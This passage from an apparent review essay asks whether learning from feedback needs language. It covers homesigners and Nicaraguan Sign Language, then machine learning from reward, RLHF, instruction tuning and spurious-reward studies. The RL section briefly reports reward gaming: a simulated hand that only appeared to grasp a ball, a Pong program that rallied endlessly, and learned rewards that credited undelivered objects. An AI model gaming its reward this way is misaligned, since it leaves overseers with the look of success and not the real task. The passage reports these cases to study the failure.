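If homesigners did not copy this structure, they might have learned it from feedback. Suppose a deaf boy tries his gestures in various orders and his mother responds correctly to only one of them. Being understood would reinforce that order, much as Sellars's trainers smile to reinforce "red" as a response to tomatoes. His mother should then understand the order well, because he would have learned it from her correct responses.

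*Successful communication does not drive language development* (Carrigan and Coppola, 2017) tested this prediction with four homesigners and their families. The homesigners, aged 16 to 26, watched short videos of simple events, such as a man kissing a woman or a sheet of paper burning, and used gestures to describe each one to a relative. Years later, their mothers and other relatives watched recordings of these descriptions as often as they liked and chose the matching picture from four. For the kiss, one of the wrong pictures showed the woman kissing the man.

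| Family | Mother's score | Other relatives' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | Older brother 62%, father 56% |
| 2 | 75% | Younger brother 71%, younger sister 71% |
| 3 | 53% | Older brother 57% |
| 4 | 48% | Younger brother 72%, younger sister 71% |

Guessing would give 25%, so all the mothers understood something. But a mother who understood only 28% of the descriptions and guessed the rest would score 46%. Each mother also heard one of her hearing children describe the same events in Spanish, and all four scored higher with the Spanish, although for one the difference could have been chance. When two people in an event could swap roles, the mothers' most common mistake was to swap them. They apparently did not use the order of the gestures to tell who did what to whom.

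Practice did not seem to help either. The number of years relatives had spent with the homesigner made no clear difference to their scores, though those who had been younger when they first dealt with him or her scored higher. These mothers had lived with their deaf children for at least twenty years.

Carrigan and Coppola checked whether the homesigners had simply left things out. An assistant who knew little about sign languages went through the descriptions and found that between 67% and 83% of each homesigner's descriptions mentioned everything important in the event. Carrigan and Coppola then gave the test to four deaf people fluent in American Sign Language (ASL), none of whom had met the homesigners. Each did better than the mother who had watched the same recordings, and the difference was clear in three of the four pairs. When a description contained enough information to identify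 the picture, the ASL signers chose correctly 82–100% of the time and the mothers 18–80%.

This largely answers the sceptic, since the strangers didn't know what the homesigners were describing. It is better evidence that the gestures were clear than that they had a grammar, because a person can mime a burning sheet of paper well without any grammar. The strangers also averaged fifteen years of schooling, against about two for the mothers, and may have been more used to tests. Carrigan and Coppola think the strangers more likely did well because they had used a visual language all their lives. Homesign may have been at a disadvantage because it was tested with recordings, while Spanish was tested live. But one mother had watched her son give his descriptions live in 2002, and she had done about equally badly then.

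The results are strong evidence against the idea that a mother's understanding selected the grammar, but weaker evidence about feedback in general. Carrigan and Coppola observed that families got by using objects in view, familiar routines and shared memories. If a boy holds out an empty cup and points to himself, his mother will bring water whichever gesture comes first. Her response rewards him for gesturing but can't teach him which order to use, just as hearing parents can't teach grammar by approving of true remarks. In 1984, Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander looked for evidence that hearing parents in the United States shaped their children's gestures through such responses, and found none.

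Misunderstanding may even have made homesign less regular. Carrigan and Coppola cite a study in which homesigners' handshapes for an object were most consistent the first time they described it. They suggest that homesigners vary or simplify their gestures when people do not understand them.

Some contact with other people may still be necessary. Carrigan and Coppola mention three deaf adolescents who seemed not to have developed a homesign system, perhaps because they had little regular social contact. It is unclear how much contact is enough. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* follows Julio, a Nicaraguan boy whose family, except for his grandmother, was not very engaged with him. Even she did not gesture with him much, but his handshapes developed grammatical distinctions.

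### A new language in Managua

A homesigner's relatives use his gestures only with him. Deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another before the 1970s, but then deaf children there began to have partners who needed gestures as much as they did. A school in Managua started with 25 deaf students in 1974 and opened to the wider public at the end of the decade. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* puts its deaf enrolment at 251 by 1983, while *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages* gives more than 400 for the schools together, including a vocational school for adolescents.

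The children arrived with their own homesigns and no common language. They created Nicaraguan Sign Language by communicating with each other, so nobody could have taught it to them. Younger children then learned it from the older ones and made it more complex. The older signers mostly did not adopt these changes, so researchers can still see earlier stages of the language by comparing people who entered the community at different times.

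Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek used this method in 2004. They asked signers to retell a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a steep street. Nicaraguans who could hear gestured as they spoke, and showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, as they happen in the real event. The first group of signers mostly did this too, but later groups more often made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Two separate signs look less like the event, but a signer can reuse "roll" for something that rolls on flat ground. LaCroix considers this compositionality distinctive of language.

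Isolated homesigners do not usually use separate gestures for the manner and direction of a movement. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that Turkish homesigners described about half of such movements with a single gesture that combined the two, and about a third with direction alone.

The fluent signers around the younger Nicaraguans did not separate the signs, so the younger signers cannot have been imitating their elders when they did, and it is hard to see who could have rewarded them for it. More plausibly, children tend to break what they see into reusable parts. They may also need contact with other children. Carrigan and Coppola report unfinished research in which children who learned from first-group parents did not make their parents' inconsistent signing more consistent, whereas the second group at school had done so. Being understood could therefore matter more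 to the growth of a shared language than it did to the beginnings of homesign.

### Counting past three

Homesigners in Nicaragua live among people who count and use money every day. This makes them a useful comparison with the Pirahã and Mundurukú of Brazil, who lack words for large exact numbers but also have less occasion to use them. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) tested four homesigners aged 20 to 29 who had paid jobs. All four could identify notes and coins and compare their values. Three did better than chance on every money task, such as judging whether nine 10-unit coins are worth more than a 100-unit note.

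The homesigners were much less exact about other things. One, retelling a story about ten sheep, held up nine fingers. When the researchers showed them cards with different numbers of objects and gave them unlimited time, the homesigners always held up the right number of fingers for one, two or three objects, but were right on only 44% of the larger sets, though their answers were usually close. Four hearing adults without schooling and two deaf ASL signers did well on the same cards. The researchers gave the ASL signers their instructions in the gestures they had used with the homesigners, so the instructions don't explain the homesigners' errors.

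Spaepen and colleagues also asked people to match a number of objects or taps. On sets above three, the homesigners were right 33% of the time, the hearing adults 91% and the ASL signers 94%. The homesigners could raise one finger for each object they saw, but none of them thought to do this when an experimenter knocked on their fist and they had to knock back the same number of times.

The homesigners did know that a set has an exact size. The experimenter put objects in a box, held up fingers for the number, and then stirred them, left them alone, took one out, put it back or doubled them. The homesigners repeated the original gesture 97% of the time when the number was the same afterwards, and never when it had changed.

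The homesigners therefore seem to have lacked a reliable way to reach the exact number. Carey's account of counting, which starts from a list of number words that adults supply, would explain this well, along with why feedback did so little. The experimenter told the homesigners when an answer on the cards was wrong and often helped them to the right one, but being told that an answer is wrong doesn't teach anyone how to count. Spaepen and colleagues leave open whether a list of number words is essential, since written numerals or tally marks might serve the same purpose. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) suggests that a late first language can affect even small numbers in deaf children, so the division at three may be less sharp than the results from these four adults suggest.

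### Predicting what a mistaken person will do

People often act on false beliefs. Psychologists use *false-belief tasks* to test whether someone understands this. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, gave deaf Nicaraguans a version in which one boy leaves the room and another moves a toy. The participant completes the story by choosing a picture of the first boy looking either where he left the toy or where it is now.

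Pyers and Senghas compared adults who had learned the early form of the language with younger signers who had learned a richer one. The adults had more life experience but used few signs for mental states, such as "think" and "know", and they failed the false-belief task. Two years later, many of the adults had learned such signs from younger people and could pass. Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, considers this conclusive evidence that language helps cause the understanding of false beliefs. The timing supports her, but the adults could have gained more than vocabulary from two years of talking with better signers. She also notes that nobody had tested whether the adults looked at the right place before they could give the right answer, as toddlers do.

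Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested homesigners, who have no shared language, using tasks that did not involve stories. Each participant saw plates with one, two and four biscuits, chose the plate with four, and discovered that those four were fake. He also matched a matchbox with a candle or some cigarettes, then opened the matchbox and found a key. A newcomer who had seen none of this then faced the same choices. The participant had to predict what the newcomer would choose, and earned five córdobas for each correct prediction, up to about US$2.75 in total.

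| Group | Passed with the fake biscuits | Passed with the matchbox |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First group of Nicaraguan signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing adults with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

People who failed always predicted that the newcomer would act on the truth, by choosing the two real biscuits or matching the box with a lock, so they had remembered the trick. The homesigners had no trouble with related tasks that did not involve beliefs. They could identify what someone across the table was looking at. When the experimenter photographed a toy duck and then replaced it with a truck, all of them knew that the developing photograph would show the duck.

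With so few people, the difference between the groups could be luck. If both groups were equally likely to pass the biscuit task, all four passes would still go to hearing adults about one time in seven. Half of the hearing adults failed, and it is hard to believe that these fluent speakers do not know that people can be mistaken, so the test probably misses some real understanding. However, larger bodies of research point to the same conclusion as Gagne and Coppola. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) describes studies in which deaf children with delayed language were also late to understand false beliefs, even on tasks that needed very few words.

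Participants who failed their first false-belief trial lost the payment and learned that their prediction was wrong, but they did no better on the second. One lost payment is too little to show that feedback could never teach them to make such predictions. However, five of the six signers in the first group had taken a version of the task ten years earlier, and they had not improved since, despite having watched people act on mistaken beliefs all that time.

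This matters for learning from praise. If a learner treated praise as a message but always assumed that the person giving it knew the facts, it would misread praise from an owner who had not looked behind the sofa.

### Rules, duties and requests

Homesigners understand many requests. In Gagne and Coppola's experiment, homesigners learned a new game from demonstrations and a few gestures, such as pointing at the plates and looking puzzled while turning a thumb up and down. They learned to choose only one item, to mark their prediction on a sheet out of the newcomer's sight, and to consider that someone else might like a different sticker. Payment helped explain the game, but it was combined with a lot of showing and pointing.

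The evidence on duties is thin. None of these studies tested whether homesigners distinguish acts that are wrong from acts that get people punished, or what they think someone owes after making a promise. Holding a job and living peacefully with a family suggest that they follow many rules, but a person can do both by learning what annoys other people.

Courts have faced related questions about deaf defendants who suffered *language deprivation*, meaning they grew up without enough access to any language. In *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), the United States Supreme Court heard the case of Theon Jackson, a deaf man who could not read or write and knew only limited sign language. Prosecutors charged him with two robberies totalling nine dollars. Doctors found that he could not understand the charges or take part in his defence, and the Court ruled that Indiana could not hold him indefinitely just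 because he was unfit for trial.

A finding that a defendant is unfit for trial is weak evidence about whether he knew that he should not steal. To be fit for trial in the United States, he must understand the proceedings and be able to help his lawyer. A man might know that a purse belongs to somebody else without knowing what a judge or a guilty plea is. Jackson's doctors also judged him to be intellectually disabled, so his case cannot isolate the effect of language. People who come before a court or a clinic are there because something has gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to homesigners who live quietly at home.

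The lives of ordinary homesigners better show how much people can do without a conventional language. Over twenty years of visits, Carrigan and Coppola saw the four in their study joke with relatives, discuss politics and talk about people who were not there. Misunderstandings were common, especially about events the other person had not seen. These cases do not refute LaCroix's claim that shared values require linguistic communication, because he could fairly say that homesign already is linguistic communication. But the mothers understood the gestures poorly outside their usual context, and the families still lived and worked together. This suggests that the families relied heavily on common routines and shared attention.

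Homesigners are a poor model of a machine that learns only from reward. They had no conventional language, but they could watch what other people did, see what someone was looking at and ask about things by pointing. They also wanted to communicate, and kept inventing ways to do it with people who often failed to understand them.

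## Machines trained from reward with no language

Unlike a homesigner, a neural network that starts from random numbers doesn't want to be understood or watch other people closely, so whatever it learns comes from its training and from what its designers built into it. Most experiments on such networks date from 2016 to 2019, before pretrained language models became the usual starting point. They test more directly than later work whether a machine needs language before it can learn anything from feedback.

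### A backflip taught by comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without a ready-made reward or words. A person watched two short video clips of the program's behaviour and chose the better one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, using the formula that developers later applied to language models, and trained the program to score highly on it. People judged less than 1% of what the program did, and the reward model scored the rest.

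The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person chose between two clips about 900 times, which took less than an hour. Each choice conveys at most one bit, so the person supplied at most about 900 bits, roughly what a computer uses to store one short sentence. The robot found the movements by practising in the simulator. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) later used 350 human annotations for the same trick. Its method started from one video of a backflip and used people's ratings to learn how closely the robot's movements resembled it.

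A machine can therefore learn from human judgements alone to do something that is hard to describe in code. But the robot learned to do a backflip without being given an instruction to understand, and teaching it another trick would have taken another set of comparisons.

This method can also teach the wrong thing. The simulated hand that only seemed to grasp a ball came from the same line of research. Christiano and colleagues found a different failure in the table-tennis game Pong when the program received all its comparisons early in training. It learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and sometimes kept the ball in play endlessly, because the reward model had learned only part of what matters in the game. Collecting comparisons of the program's latest behaviour throughout training helped correct such errors.

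### Words learned through reward

Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, tried to teach a program words. They put it in a simulated room with two objects and showed it one word, such as "ladder" or "striped". The program saw the room only as pixels. It gained a point for walking to the object that matched the word and lost a point for walking to the other one. Without the penalty, a program could have ignored the word, walked to the nearest object and still earned a point half the time. The penalty reduced the average score for guessing to zero.

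A program that had to learn 59 words from reward alone showed no learning after millions of episodes. It began to learn when the researchers also trained it to predict what it would see after its next movement, which word matched the scene in front of it, and whether a reward was coming. The fastest version made all three predictions and also learned from replays of its earlier experience.

The word predictions matter most for the question of reward because they let the program learn something about the word "ladder" before it had earned anything for finding one. The room always contained an object that fitted the word, so "ladder" appeared with ladders whatever the program did. The experiment shows that a machine can learn words without already having a language, but this machine did not learn them from reward alone.

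The program's failure with reward alone may have had more to do with vision than with language. At first it could not tell an object from a wall or walk in the direction it was looking. Hermann and colleagues compared how quickly programs learned the same twenty new words. A program that had already learned just "ball" and "tv" was much faster than one starting from nothing, and a program that had already learned twenty other words was faster still.

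The trained program could also handle new combinations of words. The researchers used 40 shapes and 13 colours and kept about a tenth of the possible pairs out of training. The program might have learned "blue" and "ladder", for example, without having met "blue ladder", but it still chose the correct object. Both objects in each test came from the unused pairs, so it could not succeed by rejecting a familiar one. Even a program that had met words only in pairs learned what each word contributed. Programs applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly, and "lighter" and "darker" to new colours less reliably.

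This is the *reading the task* grade of understanding, though most of the word combinations were as simple as "blue cup". The program also learned instructions in which word order matters, such as "pick the red object next to the green object", but in the larger two-room layout it succeeded only after practising in a single room.

In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) counted how many attempts a program took to learn from reward to follow instructions successfully 99% of the time, and how many demonstrations a program needed if it learned by imitation instead. The program moved around a grid of coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors, and its instructions came from a small artificial part of English that allows $2.48 \times 10^{19}$ different instructions. When learning from reward, it earned one only for carrying out the whole instruction, ranging from nearly 1 for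 a very quick success down to 0.1 for one that used every step allowed.

| Task in one room | Attempts with reward | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball among grey boxes | 16,000–17,000 | 8,000–12,000 |
| Go to the red ball among objects of all kinds | 261,000–334,000 | 50,000–62,000 |
| Go to whichever object the instruction names | 903,000–1,114,000 | 149,000–193,000 |
| Put one named object next to another | 2,186,000–2,727,000 | 245,000–323,000 |

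The first two tasks require no language, because the goal is always the red ball. The third only adds having to work out which object the instruction names, and it took roughly three times as many attempts as the second. If a person spent ten seconds judging each attempt, teaching the fourth task would take more than two years of eight-hour days. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that learning would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a human teacher could realistically take part.

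Better teaching helped somewhat. A program learned the first task from fewer than 2,000 demonstrations when the researchers chose new ones from the tasks it had just failed. Practice on simpler tasks helped only in some cases. Learning to go to a named object made later tasks easier, but learning to cross a maze containing a single object did not.

*BabyAI* did not include a controlled test of unseen combinations like the one with the blue ladder. But its hardest level drew on the whole language, and a million demonstrations can cover only a tiny share of the possible instructions, so many of the longer test instructions were probably new. The program that learned by imitation succeeded on 77% of the test instructions at that level. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) raised this to 90.4% with three small changes to the network. When the program learned from reward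 instead, the changes cut the number of attempts it needed by up to two-thirds. These improvements are large, but far short of the thousandfold gain that human teaching would require.

### Learning what counts as done

In both experiments a computer program decided when to give the reward, so it had to interpret every instruction correctly. Someone therefore had to write a program that understood the language to train another program to understand it. This is difficult even for the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks", because the L can be anywhere on the grid and face any direction.

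*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) replaced the checking program with a reward model that learns from examples. Its method, AGILE, starts with instructions paired with pictures of the finished result. The reward model learns to distinguish these pictures from the situations the learner reaches, and the learner earns a reward whenever the model classifies its situation as a finished result.

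As the learner improves, more of its situations are finished, and calling them failures would train the reward model to rate success as failure. The researchers therefore ignored the situations that looked most successful. In their best version, they left out the 75% of the learner's situations that the reward model rated highest and counted only the other 25% as failures.

One task had 990 possible instructions, such as putting a red circle north of a blue square. "North of" could mean anywhere above or only the space directly above. The researchers had chosen the second meaning, and the reward model had to learn this from the examples. The learner succeeded 99.5% of the time, about as well as the best learner that received its reward from a checking program. It did equally well on instructions that the researchers had kept out of training.

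That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers built the network for each instruction to follow the instruction's grammar. A network that read instructions as a plain string of words also learned the task, with 97.5% success, but Bahdanau and colleagues did not report how it did on the same test of new instructions. The method also needs many examples. The learner reached 60% success with 8,000 examples and needed more than 100,000 for its best performance.

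A second task was to arrange blocks into shapes. People judged the results by looking at them, with no checking program, and rated 58% correct. The learner succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks, but only 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

AGILE separates what an instruction asks for from how to do it, and Bahdanau and colleagues tested whether this helps when circumstances change. They made the red squares immovable, and success on instructions involving them fell from 98% to 52%. They then let the learner practise in the new conditions with the old reward model, and success rose to 69%. The old reward model still worked because the change affected how to carry out an instruction but not what counted as completing it.

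Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of knowledge more directly in *From Language to Goals*, using simulated houses and commands such as "go to the fruit bowl" and "move the cup to the bathroom". One system used ten demonstrations per task to learn which situations the demonstrator was trying to reach. The other learned to copy the best actions. In houses new to both, the first succeeded on 36.4% of tasks and the second on 8.5%. This makes sense because a fruit bowl looks much the same in any house, but the route to it differs.

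The 36.4% depended on a planner that knew the layout of the house and could calculate the best route. When the system had to find its way by trial and error, it succeeded only 8% of the time. A reward trained directly on the correct values did little better under the same conditions, at 9%, so the main difficulty was reaching the goal rather than identifying it. A common fault in the learned rewards, though, was giving credit for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down. The system also received images with every object already labelled by type, so it had to connect the word "bed" with a label but not learn what beds look like.

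### A hundred people teach a program

Wang, Liang and Manning (2016), in *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, turned Wittgenstein's builder and assistant into an online game. The player sees stacks of coloured blocks and a target arrangement, which is hidden from the computer. Only the computer can move the blocks. The player types whatever she likes, and the computer, which starts with no vocabulary, lists arrangements it could produce. She clicks on the one she meant, and the computer moves the blocks and uses her choice as feedback about her words.

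The researchers paid 100 people three dollars each to play, and every player began with an untrained program. Each game had 50 tasks of increasing difficulty and took about an hour. The players typed 10,223 utterances and chose an outcome for 8,874 of them.

Twenty-two players taught the program no language. They typed things like "how are you" and scrolled down the list to find the right arrangement, an average of 21.6 places. The other players scrolled an average of 7.4 places, and the best of them about three.

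Good teachers were brief and consistent, and built their sentences from reusable parts. Many players became better teachers as they played. Someone who began with both "remove" and "discard" settled on "remove", and "Remove the red ones" became "Remove red". One player taught the program Polish, and five taught it languages they had invented. But three players ran their words together, as in "orangeonorangerightmost", and had to scroll a lot because the program relied on spaces to separate words. Players also did badly if they described the result they wanted, such as "red orange red", instead of the action.

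With the ten players who taught it best, the program's first guess was right 49% of the time, including guesses at the start of the game, before it had learned anything. A version that memorised whole sentences was right 25% of the time. Across all 100 players, the figures were 33% and 18%.

Wang and colleagues then made the program model how the speaker chooses words. Suppose it has learned "remove red" and now receives "remove cyan" for the first time. Because "remove" has so far gone with taking away red blocks, the simple program gives that action a probability of 0.6 and taking away cyan blocks only 0.2. The improved program also estimates that a player who wanted red blocks removed would choose "remove cyan" over "remove red" 43% of the time, while one who wanted cyan blocks removed would do so 67% of the time. These estimates lower the probability of removing red blocks to 0.24 and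 raise that of removing cyan blocks to 0.38.

Psychologists have found that children reason similarly, assuming that a new word names something they have no word for yet. Adding this reasoning to the program raised its accuracy with the ten players who taught it best from 49% to 53%. It made almost no difference across all 100 players, because many did not choose their words consistently enough for it to work.

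The program learned from about 89 utterances per game, while the *BabyAI* learner needed hundreds of thousands of attempts. One reason is that a click is much more informative than praise, since picking one arrangement from a list of up to 125 can convey nearly seven bits. Another is that the program already had a small formal language for actions, with terms for four colours, the leftmost and rightmost stacks, adding and removing blocks, and "all except". That let it learn an instruction as complicated as adding an orange block to every stack but one.

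The program was therefore much like the person sorting "flurg" cards, who learned a new word for a concept she already had. Its limits support this comparison. Players often numbered the positions, but the program had no concept of a fourth position. It could take "pos 1" to mean leftmost and another number to mean rightmost, so numbers worked as long as the player mentioned only the two ends.

### What the designers supplied

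| Experiment | Possible actions | Link between words and task | Meaning of the feedback | Understanding reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Movements of the robot's joints | No words | The chosen clip is better | None, since there was no instruction |
| Hermann and colleagues | Moving, looking, selecting an object | An instruction in every episode | A program checks the object against the instruction | Reading the task, including new pairs of words |
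| Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues | Moving, carrying objects, opening doors | An instruction shown at every step | A program checks that the whole instruction is done | Reading the task, at great cost |
| Bahdanau and colleagues | Moving around, carrying blocks | Instructions paired with finished results | A learned model judges the result | Reading the task, with grammar built in for the test |
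| Fu and colleagues | Stepping, turning, picking up and dropping | Commands paired with demonstrations | A learned model scores each situation | Reading the task, unreliably in new houses |
| Wang and colleagues | A formal language of block moves | Each utterance requests one move | The click marks the outcome the player meant | Reading the task, with a simple model of the speaker built in |

These results count against the view that a machine must understand instructions before training can teach it anything. None of the learners knew any words at the start, yet several learned to carry out instructions they had not encountered before. Hermann and colleagues did not tell their program that the text mattered. It learned this because the word was the only clue to which object would earn a reward. However, the teacher, whether a player or a checking program, understood the language from the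 start, as in Sellars's account of children.

The experiments provide much less evidence about whether a machine can learn to infer what a speaker means. In the worlds built by Hermann, Chevalier-Boisvert and their colleagues, nobody said "fridge" but meant the cupboard. The reward always matched the literal instruction, so a learner gained nothing by considering the speaker's intention. Wang and colleagues' program did reason about the player, but only because its designers had written that reasoning into it.

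Learning a signal's meaning from reward can also fail when more than one action earns the reward. Najar and colleagues, whose robot learned what gestures meant while it learned a task, give the example of a maze with two equally good routes. If the teacher gestures "left" at a junction, but the robot has already found that going straight on works just as well, it may conclude that the gesture means "straight on". Theories of unlabelled feedback avoid this problem by assuming that most actions are wrong.

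### Later work

Luketina and colleagues found in 2019 that most research combining reinforcement learning with language used artificial language, partly because training required more instructions than people could practically write. They recommended starting with networks that had already learned from ordinary text. Such a network represents "scorpion" much as it represents "spider", because the two words appear in similar sentences. A program that has learned to avoid spiders might then respond sensibly to "avoid the scorpion" the first time.

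*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes SIMA, a project to build agents that follow free-form instructions in many 3D environments, including commercial video games. The agents see the screen and act through a keyboard and mouse, so they need no special list of actions for each game. But they learned mainly by imitating people and used some pretrained components, so they are a poor test of what reward alone can do.

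The BabyLM Challenge comes closer to the older question. It is a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence. In 2025 the organisers added an interaction track, in which a small model can learn from a teacher's responses as well as from a fixed body of text. The track can test whether interaction reduces the amount of text a model needs, but it can't easily test whether feedback could replace the text, because the models still learn language largely by predicting words.

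## Language models: what reward adds to a learner that already reads

Before a large language model receives its first reward, it has processed far more text than any BabyLM entrant. That text includes many requests, people's responses to them, and other people's opinions of the responses. Feedback might still teach the model what people want, or it might only select among things the model already represents. Either would produce a helpful assistant, so people can't tell which happened from ordinary use. To find out, researchers have cut the training down, removed the instructions or replaced the rewards with noise, then checked how much of the good behaviour remained.

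### A small model that people preferred to a large one

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn its language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the system's answers to about 33,000 others.

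People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples to help it follow instructions, so prompting closed part of the gap without further training.

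InstructGPT's training prompts were mostly in English and very few involved code, but the model could still summarise code, answer questions about it and sometimes follow instructions in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues thought it had generalised the notion of following instructions, though they based this on informal trials. GPT-3 could do the same tasks but needed more careful prompting. The *BabyAI* learner needed hundreds of thousands of demonstrations to follow instructions in a tiny artificial language, while InstructGPT needed almost none for languages already in GPT-3's pretraining data.

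InstructGPT was trained on the contractors' written answers before it was trained on their rankings. People preferred it 73% of the time to a baseline trained on the written answers alone, so the rankings added something. Practice with instructions was not enough by itself. Versions of GPT-3 trained on two large collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached were preferred to the same baseline only 27% and 30% of the time. InstructGPT seems to have learned from the rankings what sort of answer the contractors liked, which a model could not learn from the instructions alone.

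### Following instructions without training on them

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. *LIMA* trained a pretrained model on 1,000 varied prompts with answers in the style of a helpful assistant, using no rewards or rankings. According to *OpenScholar* (2024), people judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

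This is impressive for 1,000 examples, but people still preferred GPT-4 more than half the time. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such results show only that superficial methods can achieve part of alignment, without measuring how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely enough to test the hypothesis. Its supporters had cited three different kinds of evidence: how few examples a model needs, how few of its parameters have to change, and how much a good prompt can do.

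Developers normally train a model on pairs of instructions and answers, such as a request for a tiramisu recipe and the recipe. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept the answers from the *LIMA* data but left the instructions blank. The model could learn what good answers look like, but no example connected an answer with a request.

The model still followed instructions. A language model acting as judge preferred its answers to those of a model trained on the complete pairs about 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. Without any of this training, the same pretrained models won less than 5% of the time.

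Hewitt and colleagues checked several other explanations. Pretraining may already have included instructions, because some developers mix them into the text. They therefore tested both Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included such data. The answers might also have revealed the missing instructions. Slightly under 10% restated them, but removing the restatements from OLMo's training made almost no difference. The labels marking the user's and assistant's turns might have been a hint, but meaningless labels led to the same conclusions.

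They also tested whether the model could match answers to requests before the extra training. Given an instruction, the pretrained Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the correct answer than to a good answer to a different instruction 80% of the time, compared with 77% after ordinary instruction training. The pretrained model could therefore already match answers to requests, but it failed to produce them because other continuations, such as a second request, were more probable.

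Training on a single narrow task had a similar, weaker effect:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B: wins against full instruction training | OLMo-7B: wins against full instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from titles | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
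| Recipes from titles | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems would produce a recipe when asked for one. Training on chess games barely helped, so not every kind of extra training works. Hewitt and colleagues then used three handwritten rules, instead of training, to adjust Llama-2-7B's word probabilities. The rules gradually raised the chance of ending the answer, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. The adjusted model won 24.4% of comparisons, although the rules contained no information about any instruction.

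These results are strong evidence that a pretrained model can understand a task described in words before it gets any feedback. They don't show that understanding has to come first, because every model tested already had it. The models got that understanding from pretraining text, which was full of people asking for things and getting them.

### Rewards that carry no information

If feedback mainly selects among existing abilities, even poor feedback might sometimes help. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this with mathematics, where a program can normally reward a model for each correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

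| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer in 64 earlier attempts by the model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each answer had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the required box | 13.8 |

A robot would learn nothing about tidying if its owner tossed a coin to decide whether to praise it. Random rewards also contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model or from the training method.

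Shao and colleagues pointed to this model's habit of working through problems by writing Python code, although it could not run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and only 28.0% without. During training with wrong or random rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more. But this increase can explain only part of the 21-point gain in accuracy. If accuracy for each kind of answer had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised overall accuracy by only 12 points, from about 49% to 61%.

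They attributed the effect of random rewards to a limit on how far each training update can move any word's probability. The training algorithm raises the probability of answers that score above average and lowers the rest. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A word with a probability of 0.5 must stay between 0.4 and 0.6. For a word at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so it never restricts an increase. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, but this asymmetry could gradually favour words that were already likely.

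With random or wrong rewards, models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, usually stayed about the same or got worse. OLMo improved substantially only with correct rewards. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage for Qwen on problems from the AIME 2025 competition, which were written too late to appear in its training data. The other rewards changed its accuracy on those problems by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

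That pattern suggests that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested this by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems released after Qwen, the Qwen model reproduced none of the endings and got 2% of the answers right.

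Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, each with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. They concluded that random rewards had made Qwen recall answers it had memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by locating the network layers through which, it argues, such training makes the model recall memorised answers.

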